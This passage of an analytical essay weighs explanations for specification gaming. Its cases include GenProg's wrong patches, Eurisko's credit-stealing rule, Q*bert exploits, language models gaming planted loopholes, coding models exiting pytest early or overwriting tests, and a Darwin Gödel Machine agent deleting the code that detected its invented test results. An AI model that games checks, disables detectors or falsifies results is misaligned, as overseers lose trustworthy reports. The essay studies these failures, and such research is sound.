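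All 414 patches got full marks from the system that GenProg was searching against, so the 409 wrong ones, about 99%, gamed the score. That percentage is a share of top scores, though, and is a poor guide to the share of objectives that GenProg gamed. To estimate that share, we can count each defect's set of tests as one objective. GenProg got full marks on 55 of the 105 defects but truly fixed only 2, so it gamed 53, or about half. If we leave out the patches that passed only because of faulty test scripts, wrong patches passed for 16 defects, or 15%.

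Both rates are far above the 1% in the invented example that supported the weak form of the forecast, and neither involves a neural network. But both come from one type of objective and from tests that turned out to be poor.

The count calls for some caution. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did rather than bugs. Two of the researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had also built rival repair systems, which gave them a reason to find fault. But the team produced a test case exposing each patch they judged wrong, and the fixes written by the programs' own developers generally agreed with their judgments. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports a similar pattern for different bugs and three other tools. Of 84 patches that passed the tests, 11 were correct, 61 were wrong, and the analysts could not decide on 12.

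Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, give a reason why wrong patches are chosen so often. They counted the candidate patches available to their own two systems, SPR and Prophet, for 69 defects that were real bugs. For 45 of the 69, no candidate was correct. For the rest, wrong patches that passed every test typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. A search that relies only on test results and stops at the first patch to pass every test will nearly always stop at a wrong one. Even a weak search can find such patches. RSRepair, which tries changes at random, had 44 test-passing patches in Qi and colleagues' sample, of which 4 were correct.

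PHP was the exception, with only tens of wrong patches passing the tests for each correct one. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP having about ten times as many tests as any other program in the set. For three PHP defects, every patch that passed was correct. Thorough testing therefore helped a great deal, as the shared-habits explanation predicts, but for most PHP defects wrong patches still outnumbered correct ones. Long and Rinard also found that widening the set of candidate patches often led their systems to find fewer correct ones, because the wider set contained more wrong patches that passed. That is closer to what the general explanation predicts.

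Qi and colleagues also corrected the test scripts, added tests that caught each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests to catch those too, GenProg produced no patches.

The optimizer was weak, so this result is only limited evidence for careful objectives. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so a partial repair scored no better than no repair, and evolution had no gradual improvements to select. Qi and colleagues note that evolutionary search can easily turn into random search under these conditions. The general explanation concerns strong optimizers, and this experiment never tested the improved objectives against one.

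The programs' own developers wrote most of the tests, to check each other's work. Qi and colleagues remark that thin tests may suit human programmers, who understand the wider program and want to fix it. An optimizer lacks both that understanding and that goal. This suggests that the habit to blame might be, more exactly, using a measure designed for checking good-faith work as the target of a search. The carbon model and the geologists' criterion also fit this description.

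### A rule that took credit

Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat created in the early 1980s, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to make discoveries in fields such as set theory and chip design. It used neither a neural network nor a standard evolutionary algorithm. The heuristics could also work on each other, generalising one or splitting another into special cases. Each had a number called its Worth, which Lenat intended to record how useful the heuristic had been.

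In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reports that H59, one of the first rules the program created, soon had nearly the highest possible Worth score. He could not at first tell why, but when he monitored the rule, he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. This kind of trick was hard to block because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rules could not modify.

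H59 further weakens the explanation that gaming is specific to neural networks, and it extends the range of optimizers. It is one of the few recorded cases in which symbolic AI, the dominant approach before neural networks, gamed a score. But it is a single case, and Lenat does not report how many other rules worked as intended. Eurisko is also closer to evolution than it first looks, since it changes its rules, tests the results and keeps the better ones. Lenat called one of its projects a "heuristically-guided evolution process".

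That project was to design fleets for the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules in which players spend an imaginary budget on spaceships. The game's designers had modelled it mathematically and concluded that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships, and most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought something like that. Eurisko won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

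Many of Eurisko's advantages came from quirks of the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. It also included a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit, which could hold off an opponent while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs. The organisers changed the rules to remove most of these quirks. Eurisko then found different ones and won in 1982 with a new fleet that was fast and had no armour.

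If this is gaming, it is unusually good evidence against the narrow version of the shared-habits explanation. People outside AI wrote the objective, at length and for profit, with human players in mind, and a repaired version also failed. But it is doubtful that this counts as gaming. Lenat wanted to win the tournament and the program won it, so he got what he intended, and only the game's designers were disappointed. He describes the discoveries as loopholes but says finding them was no fault, because winning was the aim. He also took 60% of the credit, because after every 12 hours or so of computing he went through the results and threw out rules he thought were bad, so the fleets are a poor example of an optimizer working alone.

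### Game scores and neural networks

The Coast Runners boat that went in circles is the standard example of specification gaming in deep reinforcement learning. It did a lot to make the problem familiar, but it rules out very little, because all three explanations predict trouble when a neural network agent pursues a carelessly designed score.

The arcade game Q\*bert is a more useful case. A team at the University of Freiburg trained a player for it using evolution strategies, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a whole set of numbers and moves towards the changes that score well. Lehman and colleagues note that the player in this kind of work is typically a deep neural network, so the case combines an evolutionary optimizer with the kind of system that reinforcement learning usually trains.

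The player found two bugs. In the first, it lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and collected the points for the kill. The game did not count this as a lost life, so the player could repeat it until time ran out. The second bug, which was new, occurred when the player finished the opening level in a certain sequence. The platforms started to blink, and the score climbed while the player wandered about. The best score in the field went from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

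Evolution strategies produced this result, so the cause cannot lie in reinforcement learning algorithms alone, though it could still lie in the networks. The case also matters for judging how much testing is enough. People had played Q\*bert for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the second bug. It is hard to imagine an ordinary research project testing more thoroughly than that. But players who want to finish a level are not looking for exploits, and a tester who was might have found this one.

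### Language models and planted loopholes

GenProg gamed the same tests that guided its search. The language models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied had already finished training, and the researchers observed them on new tasks whose scoring the models could see or guess. It is an open question whether this behavior has the same cause as the gaming seen in evolutionary search. If it does, language models are a third source of evidence for one phenomenon; otherwise, they are a first source for another.

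Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, three for coding and five for other work, each with a deliberate loophole. In one, the model handles customer service and must give each customer a link for rating it. It counts as gaming if the model leaves out the link more often with rude customers than with friendly ones. In another, a sales agent needs $45,000 more to meet its quota on the last day of the quarter. The day's emails contain one valid sale, worth $30,024, so the agent can reach the quota only by recording something it should not, such as a colleague's sale. In two of the coding settings, one test expects a wrong answer, so a program can pass every test only by getting that case wrong.

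Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. All these models are large neural networks, so the difference must come from how developers built and trained them, and being a neural network does not determine how often a model games.

The comparison that matters most for the three explanations used four pairs of models with openly available weights. In each pair, the second model was produced by training the first with reinforcement learning on problems that reward good reasoning. The second model gamed more in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, the increase was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings, possibly because many of the training tasks were coding problems.

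The researchers' view that reasoning training gives rise to gaming rests mainly on these results. That view leans towards the network-specific explanation, but the data may not support it. The starting models already gamed, and training raised the rate. They also struggled more with the complicated settings and sometimes did not get far enough to cheat, so some of the increase may come from greater ability, which the general explanation would predict for any optimizer. Because the sample contained only neural networks, it cannot show that gaming is specific to them.

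The researchers also acknowledge that, without access to the developers' training data, they can't tell whether models carry over specific exploits that training rewarded or learn a style of reasoning that leads to gaming. The second possibility is more worrying for the argument from recurrence. A program evolved by GenProg games only the tests that selected it. A language model that learns to exploit loopholes in training and then does so in an unrelated sales task is doing something GenProg cannot do, and that a successor to deep learning might not do either.

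The effect of reasoning effort, meaning how much text a model may write to itself before it answers, slightly supports the general explanation. All six models gamed more on high effort than on low, as one would expect if thinking longer is a kind of search. But the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less with more effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models also gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it, which doesn't fit a simple link between search and gaming.

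Instructions greatly reduced gaming in some settings. In the data-entry setting, telling models to skip any task they could not do cut gaming rates to below 3% for every model except Grok, which dropped to 7%. Telling models not to log improper sales brought gaming in the sales setting close to zero. Similar warnings had less effect in the coding settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues caution that real users would not know which exploits to warn against.

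Unlike most of the anecdotes, this study can give rates, because the researchers also counted the runs in which models did not exploit the flaw. These rates still aren't comparable with GenProg's. The flaws in GenProg's tests were unintended, so its figures partly measure how often ordinary objectives have exploitable flaws. The language models were given such a flaw in every run, so their rates measure only how often a model exploits one. For the same reason, the study can't help separate the general explanation from the shared-habits one.

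### Which explanation does each case weaken?

One sound case of gaming without a neural network is enough to refute the claim that only neural networks game their specifications, and there are several. The additional cases mostly guard against the possibility that someone misremembered or misdescribed the first. They don't test the weaker claim that neural networks game more often or more harmfully, because no two cases provide rates of gaming on comparable objectives.

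The useful evidence for choosing between the general and shared-habits explanations is what happened after people repaired an objective. The carbon model and the war game failed again after one repair, while Ofria's third rule and the strengthened program tests held. The two repairs that held faced fairly weak optimizers, and the people who made the two that failed did not expect a thorough search for another loophole. Both explanations can account for all four results. In the table, "weakened" refers to the strict claim that only trained networks game their objectives.

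| Case | Optimizer | What it searched over | Who wrote the objective | Network-specific explanation | General or shared habits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms | Evolution | Positions of atoms | Physicists | Weakened | Slightly favours general, since a patched model failed again |
| Ofria's replication test | Evolution by competition | Self-copying programs | The experimenter | Weakened | Unclear, since two repairs failed and a third held |
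| GenProg | Evolution | Changes to code | Mostly the programs' developers | Weakened | Unclear, since better tests ended gaming by a weak search |
| Eurisko's H59 | Rule-guided search | Heuristics | Lenat | Weakened | Does not separate them |
| Eurisko's fleets | Rule-guided search with human culling | Fleet designs | Game designers | Weakened, if this is gaming | Slightly favours general, if this is gaming |
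| Coast Runners boat | Reinforcement learning | A neural network | Whoever set the block rewards | Fits | Does not separate them |
| Q\*bert | Evolution strategies | Typically a neural network | Game developers | Fits, unless it blames only reinforcement learning | Slightly favours general, since decades of play missed a bug |
| Language models in eight settings | Training on text, then reinforcement learning | A neural network | Researchers, who planted the loopholes | Fits, and its authors lean this way | Does not separate them |

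## How far do the cases share researchers, test environments and training text?

Cases that look separate can depend on one another. The same people may have collected them, the same tests may have scored the programs, or a language model may have been trained on descriptions of earlier cases before it produced its own. Comparing optimizers and objectives would not reveal these links.

### Who collected the cases

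Four of the eight cases in the table (the carbon atoms, Ofria's replication test, GenProg and the Q\*bert player) appear in one collection. Lehman and colleagues compiled it by sending a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution and choosing 32 stories, which covered the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen story became a co-author. Some contributors were colleagues, such as Punch and Ofria, who both worked at Michigan State University.

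This would be a serious problem if the collection were the only evidence. Contributors gained authorship by supplying a striking story, and most such stories had circulated by word of mouth, which Lehman and colleagues call prone to error. They asked for first-hand accounts and describe the result as fact-checked. Better still, two cases without a neural network have support from outside the collection. Qi and colleagues, who had a motive to find fault, reran GenProg's patches, and Lenat published his own account of the H59 rule in 1983.

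A few researchers also link the optimizer families. Jeff Clune, one of the three organising lead authors on the evolution collection, is also a senior author of *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a coding agent built on a language model gamed its score while rewriting its own code. Krakovna, Everitt, Leike and Legg, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2020 post, had earlier helped to write AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments that other researchers have since used to test language models. Jonathan Uesato, another co-author of the post, later supervised an Anthropic experiment on whether training a model on text about gaming makes it game.

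This overlap matters little. People who have catalogued gaming are quicker to notice it and call it gaming, so they probably report more of it. But their awareness doesn't make a program misbehave, and Zhang and colleagues published the code change their agent used to game its score, so anyone can inspect it. The overlap would matter more if one person had written the faulty objectives in several families. The physicists who supplied the carbon model and the programmers who wrote GenProg's tests were not reported to have worked on the newer systems.

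The lists of examples have a bigger weakness, which is that they copy entries from one another. Krakovna maintains a master list, announced in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, that merges several older lists, including the evolution collection. An anecdote that appears in three lists may therefore be a single case copied twice. The master list's length also partly reflects publicity, because anyone can submit an entry through an online form and a number of new submissions came in after the post drew public attention.

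Readers also remember the odd entries best. One reader of the post singled out an agent that trained inside a learned simulation of a shooting game and found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. Because uneventful runs go unreported, a list of 60 entries could come from 600 projects with specification gaming in one out of ten, or from 60,000 with it in one out of a thousand.

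Selection can also make the families look more alike than they are. Krakovna includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor. If evolved programs and language models mostly fail in different ways, but both sometimes fail in ways that look like cheating, a list built on a single definition would contain only those shared failures. The recurrence would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence of how optimizers in general go wrong.

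Selective reporting therefore matters a great deal for how often gaming happens, and hardly at all for whether it happens in several families.

### The same tests in different families

GenProg and modern coding models have both exploited tests that rely on exit codes, as most of libtiff's test scripts did. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes training four openly available language models on programming problems scored by pytest, a standard Python tool. Several of the models learned to shut pytest down with a successful exit code before it could record a failure.

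GenProg and these models are very different optimizers, but both faced a test that judged success by an exit code. Their similar behavior may be weaker evidence for the general explanation than it seems, because it could be due more to that kind of test than to anything optimizers have in common. If so, a successor to deep learning would have the same problem only if it faced tests of that kind.

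AI researchers normally share tests, and the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the history of this practice in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. AI researchers once judged progress much as other scientists do, through peer review and argument about theory. Funding collapsed in the 1980s after disappointing results, and the US government then pushed the field towards benchmarks, fixed tasks with a numerical score. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks made progress fast and easy to see but discouraged exploration, and that the field eventually concentrated on ever-larger deep learning models.

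Their work on the concentration of methods doesn't give a figure for how many gaming cases share a benchmark, but it explains why the same few tests recur. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix real software faults, and describe it as one of the most widely used coding benchmarks. A flaw in such a test can produce a case of gaming in every laboratory that uses it.

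The clearest example of a test moving from one family to another is AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small grid puzzles published in 2017 for reinforcement-learning agents. In some of them the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. Boat Race, for example, rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score tracks progress around the course. Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text and gave them to language models without telling the models the goal.

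OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile, much as the Coast Runners boat circled the same blocks. But it earned only about 9 points of visible reward, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 by completing proper laps. GPT-5-mini's strategy did badly even on the visible reward, so it is closer to plain failure than to gaming.

The researchers then trained smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning on the visible reward. These are better cases. In Boat Race, the two largest of these models earned about 22 points of visible reward, nearly as much as the model that did laps, but their hidden scores were near zero. Before reinforcement learning, the small models had scored near the floor and shown no gap between visible and hidden scores, so Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training on the reward produced it. That conclusion is reasonable, but models that weak might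 have shown no gap regardless of what they had learned from their training text.

Reusing an environment helps because it holds the objective fixed while the optimizer changes. Brown similarly kept his method and swapped pollen for stone. But the swap has to remove something that a rival explanation needs, and replacing one neural network with another still leaves a neural network in place. Testing a learner without one in the same grid would be more informative. Like Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' eight settings, Boat Race is also limited because its designers planted the flaw.

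Reuse can also be hard to spot. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) rewrites five of the Gridworlds as office tasks. Boat Race becomes a support desk where an agent can game the measure of resolved tickets, and another grid becomes a compliance review in which the auditor is sometimes away. The rewards keep their original structure, so someone who found a model gaming both Boat Race and the support desk might count one laboratory case and one business case, even though both are versions of the same test.

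Shared tests weaken the argument from recurrence most against the shared-habits explanation, where it is already weakest. They weaken it much less against the network-specific explanation, because a program without a neural network can also game a borrowed test.

### What language models have read

Evolutionary algorithms don't learn from written accounts of earlier experiments, but language models train on a large part of the internet, most likely including articles about boats that go in circles and programs that delete the answer file. When a language model cheats on a test, it may be repeating something from its training text.

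In preliminary work at Anthropic, published in January 2025 as *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training text can have this effect. They used a language model to write two large sets of fictional documents. In one set, Claude, Anthropic's model, cheats whenever it gets the chance, and in the other it always does what the user intended. Both sets discussed cheating in general terms without demonstrating it. They continued training several models on one set or the other, then gave them office-style requests that tempted them to cut corners. The table shows how often two of the models gamed the request.

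| Model | No added documents | Documents in which Claude cheats | Documents in which Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series ("XL") | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Documents about cheating roughly doubled the rate in both models, and documents about honesty lowered it a little. But the documents about cheating did not raise the rate in a model called L, and the researchers could not say why. Some of the behaviour was mild, such as an exaggerated product review. The most blatant form was overwriting the function that tests a program, which Haiku attempted in 0.02% of cases without the documents and 0.09% with them.

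The researchers then added the kinds of training that developers normally use to make a model helpful and harmless. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or within error of zero, but some versions still showed smaller increases in subtler behaviour. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. Gaming increased in every model, whichever documents it had been trained on, though models trained on documents about cheating mentioned reward more often in their reasoning.

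So training text can raise or lower the rate of gaming, but this experiment can't show how much of the gaming in ordinary models comes from it. The researchers added up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of documents on one theme, all at the end of the first stage of training, which made the theme far more prominent than it is on the internet. The models in the "no added documents" column had also already learned from ordinary text, which may well include discussions of gaming. A cleaner test would be to train a capable model on text with all such discussions removed.

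Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also trained their models on text, using invented documents that explained how the testing software worked. The documents included three known ways to defeat it, all taken from an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The models then used these tricks during reinforcement learning on programming problems, even though the instructions never mentioned cheating. A coding model might realistically learn this way, since documentation of testing software is common on the internet. But the experiment is weak evidence of recurrence, because the loopholes were borrowed and the models did not have to discover them.

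The same researchers found that gaming can pass from one model to another without retraining. They showed a second model up to ten programs that a cheating model had written for other problems, then asked it to solve a new one. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter evaluation. After seeing ten examples of a trick that adds a file to alter how pytest reports failures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its submissions, compared with 17% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and under 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Examples from models that had gone through the reinforcement learning but had not read the documents led to almost no hacks.

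The researchers staged these exchanges, so the percentages don't measure how often hacks spread in real projects. They do show that three models cheating in one shared codebase may be a single case, because two of them may have copied the third.

Language models also make the same mistakes without seeing each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

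*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen models voting together got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Wimsatt calculated that independent sources would rarely all be wrong together, but these models were clearly not independent.

Both studies measured wrong answers, not gaming. Models may also agree for reasons other than shared training text. Some wrong answers are easy to fall for, just as some loopholes are easy to find, and GenProg found the weakness in exit codes without any training text. Still, two language models that game similar tests should not by default count as independent cases, even if rival companies built them. Training text is the most important of the three links, but only for language models.

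### Hybrid systems

Like AlphaEvolve, some other recent systems put a language model inside an evolutionary loop. The idea has roots in the evolution community. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Lehman and colleagues in 2023 used language models trained on code instead of random mutations. A case from such a system could easily be counted under both evolution and language models.

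The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent rewrites part of its own code, but the language model it uses stays the same. A benchmark then scores the new version, which joins the archive if it can still edit code.

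In one run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a conversation became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code log special markers whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in Claude's own text, Claude was inventing a result. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a partial but genuine fix. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes because it had deleted the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers, so the detector could no longer catch invented results.

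It is hard to tell whether the gaming came from the language model or from the scoring. The comments in the altered code describe the change as a switch to a more structured format, and the researchers had hidden the detector from the agent. The model may have only been tidying up, with scoring then rewarding a change that happened to raise the score, as it did when GenProg emptied a list. Or the model may have inferred how the detector behaved. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more common when they did not hide the detector, which suggests that the model uses information about the detector when it is available.

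Either way, this was one event with one objective. It can't show that evolution games objectives without a neural network, because a neural network wrote the change. It also can't confidently be attributed to the language model alone, since repeated scoring and selection may have contributed. Separating the two would mean replacing the language model with random edits, or keeping the model and removing selection. Zhang and colleagues ran versions with parts of the system removed, but they compared how well those versions coded, not how often they cheated. The frequent reward hacking in AlphaEvolve is hard to attribute for the same reason.

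More cases of this sort are likely. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. If researchers classify the hybrids as evolutionary, the number of evolutionary cases will grow without adding evidence about systems that have no neural networks.

### Why the older cases keep most of their weight

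The dates are the best reason to think that the recurrence is more than one phenomenon reported many times. H59 was stealing credit in the early 1980s, before benchmarks dominated AI and decades before any language model could have been trained on an account of it. GenProg also predates today's language models. Training text can only influence later systems, so if a chatbot borrowed a trick from GenProg, that would weaken only the chatbot's case as evidence.

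The older cases also share few tests. A physics model scored the carbon atoms, a separate test environment measured Ofria's organisms, and H59 exploited a number that Lenat made up for his own program. The Q\*bert player is an exception because reinforcement-learning researchers also use Atari games as a standard test, though its controller was probably a neural network anyway.

Selective reporting affects the old cases as much as the new ones, so apart from GenProg's, the old cases are still poor evidence of how often specification gaming occurs. But all of them would have to be wrong, for unrelated reasons, before there was no sound case without a neural network. Their early dates don't count against the shared-habits explanation, because people were writing careless objectives long before 1983.

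## How far do the cases share the same ways of writing objectives?

The people who wrote most of these objectives were following ordinary practice, so "careless" is too harsh a word. Designers scoring evolved robots, game-playing agents or language models all tend to pick something easy to measure, add bonus points for intermediate steps, try the objective in a simulator or against a set of tests, and patch it when the system misbehaves. Several research teams have studied these habits and counted how often they lead to a faulty objective.

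### Bonus points and patches

Evolutionary robotics uses artificial evolution to produce controllers for robots. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2009) surveys the scores used in the field. Some counted only success, such as the number of objects a robot had carried to its nest. Far more rewarded partial progress or particular behaviour. For example, a designer who wants robots to avoid obstacles might reward them for turning when a front sensor detects something close. Evolution then selects for turning, which is not quite the same as avoiding collisions. Designers arrived at most such scores by trial and error. Only about 40% of the work used neural networks, so rewarding partial progress or particular behaviour does not depend on them.

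Some scoring rules still contain fixes for specification gaming. One team scored robots on distance travelled but let them settle before measuring, since a robot could otherwise earn points by falling over. Another deducted 30 points from any robot that only spun on the spot.

Designers add bonus points partly because the search needs them. Randomly generated controllers almost never complete a difficult task, so if only success counts, they all score zero and evolution has nothing to select. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when rewards are rare. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means extra reward for behaviour that seems likely to lead to success. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a standard simulated walking task in which the designers reward survival and forward movement and penalise control effort.

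The leading textbooks advise designers to reward the outcome they want and leave the method to the system. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. In at least 13, the reward depended on methods as well as outcomes, for example by adding points for staying near the centre of the lane or subtracting them for changing lanes. A car that loses points for changing lanes has less reason to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

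Knox and colleagues also compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Staying parked is clearly better, but in seven of the nine papers where they could calculate the total reward for both, the crash earned more.

For example, suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 100-kilometre trip and loses 10 points for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40 points, while staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 60 makes crashing halfway worse than staying parked, because it now earns −10. But if 10% of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, driving still earns more than staying parked, with an average of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 point. By this second test, which compares average earnings from driving with staying parked, none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate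 for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply.

These calculations used only the reward formulas, so the flaws exist whichever optimizer is used. Yet Knox and colleagues saw no blatant exploits in the published papers. They suggest that trial and error had caught the worst ones, since all eight teams that described their process had tuned the reward until the car drove acceptably. If so, faulty objectives are much more common than reported cases of gaming. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final system for longer than the versions they used for tuning, so a loophole that didn't appear during tuning could appear in the final system.

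### Thirty people write a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people write rewards for a task with a known right answer. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each of the 30 participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm and its settings and to write a reward function. They wrote the function by setting four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

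Giving 1 point whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked, because every available algorithm could learn from that reward. But 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both. The best strategy was then to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points a step without eating. The Coast Runners boat circled its reward blocks for much the same reason.

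Most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good each one seemed. They overlooked that the algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good state that lasts can earn more total reward than an excellent one that takes effort to reach. While 83% also wrote a reward that worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, only 47% wrote one that worked when they were in opposite corners.

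Most participants were students, and they had one hour and one toy task. Professionals have more time to find their mistakes, but their tasks are much harder to specify. Booth and colleagues identified failures by calculating the best possible behaviour under each reward, which a weak learner might never have found. Their separate survey of 24 practitioners supports the point about habits more directly, since 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

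Booth and colleagues also found that a reward tuned for one optimizer may work badly with another. One reward function led to a score of about 232,000 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another. Anyone who changes the optimizer may therefore have to tune the reward again, and the same habits in writing rewards could cause problems again.

### Flawed checks for language models

Developers reward language models in three main ways, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). They train a separate model to predict which answers people or other AI systems will prefer, apply a fixed rule such as running tests on a program, or have another language model judge the answer. The reward often comes only once, at the end of the answer, so bonus points for intermediate steps seem to matter less here than in robotics, but the other three habits are easy to find.

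In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the rule-based checks that decide whether a model has completed an office-style task, by adding a mistake to correct solutions and running the checks on them. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the checks rejected all 168 solutions with missing or wrong work. But in 6 of 48 tasks they passed a solution that did everything correctly and then repeated its last action, for example by sending a colleague the same payment request twice. In WorkArena, which uses business software, a check run after the form was submitted passed all 36 solutions that also filled in a field the task hadn't mentioned.

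Abrich wrote the mistakes after reading the code of the checks, so these counts don't show how common such gaps are. A duplicate request also earns no more reward than a correct solution, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it. The AppWorld cases therefore show flaws in an objective but not yet gaming.

Two larger audits used language models to attack the checks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models tried to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. They could not see the checks' code, but succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), the corresponding figure was 16% of 1,968 tasks. The two sets of tasks may overlap, so these may not be independent estimates. Both audits measured how many checks models could beat when trying to cheat, not how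 often models cheat unprompted.

Models find such gaps during training without being told to look for them. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that, before its team added defences, coding agents edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the project's version history, which can contain the answer, in 4.6% to 20.5%. The team then hid the history and withheld the tests until grading. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes repeating such checks every one to three days during training, each time searching at least 10,000 sessions for signs of trouble such as an agent reading the grader's files. This is the cycle of patching that Nelson and colleagues and Knox and colleagues describe, on a far larger scale.

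### Weakening an explanation without weakening the forecast

Faulty objectives are common enough to explain gaming in all three families without any general law about optimizers. This weakens the case for the general explanation, but it weakens the forecast much less, because a successor's builders may well keep the same habits in writing objectives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast is 90% likely if the general explanation is true. If the shared-habits explanation is true instead, suppose it is 90% likely if the habits last and 20% likely if they don't. With an 80% chance that the habits last, switching entirely from the general explanation to the shared-habits one would lower the forecast only from 90% to 76% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). With a 30% chance that they last, the forecast would fall to 41%.

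If shared habits explain the cases, the important question is whether people will keep writing objectives in the same way. They have kept these habits through several changes of method, from evolved robots to language models. Good advice has not been enough to change them. A textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto recommends rewarding only outcomes, but Booth and colleagues point out that the two broke this rule in an example by adding a bonus for exploration. AppWorld's guide for task writers recommends the kind of count that would have caught the duplicate requests, but those two sets of tasks don't include it.

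Using AI to write objectives may not change these habits either. Researchers now use language models to propose a reward, train on it, look at the result and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that follow this loop. Most of the models' rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Nine of the resulting controllers earned more than 75% of the available score on benchmark tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, but two of the study's researchers judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple controllers by hand, without any learning, that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The fault therefore lay in the benchmark's score, which the language models had not written.

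Designers add bonus points to help a search that learns little from rare successes. They might stop if a successor to deep learning could learn well from success and failure alone, but they would still be tempted to choose an outcome that is easy to measure.

### Could any written objective be good enough?

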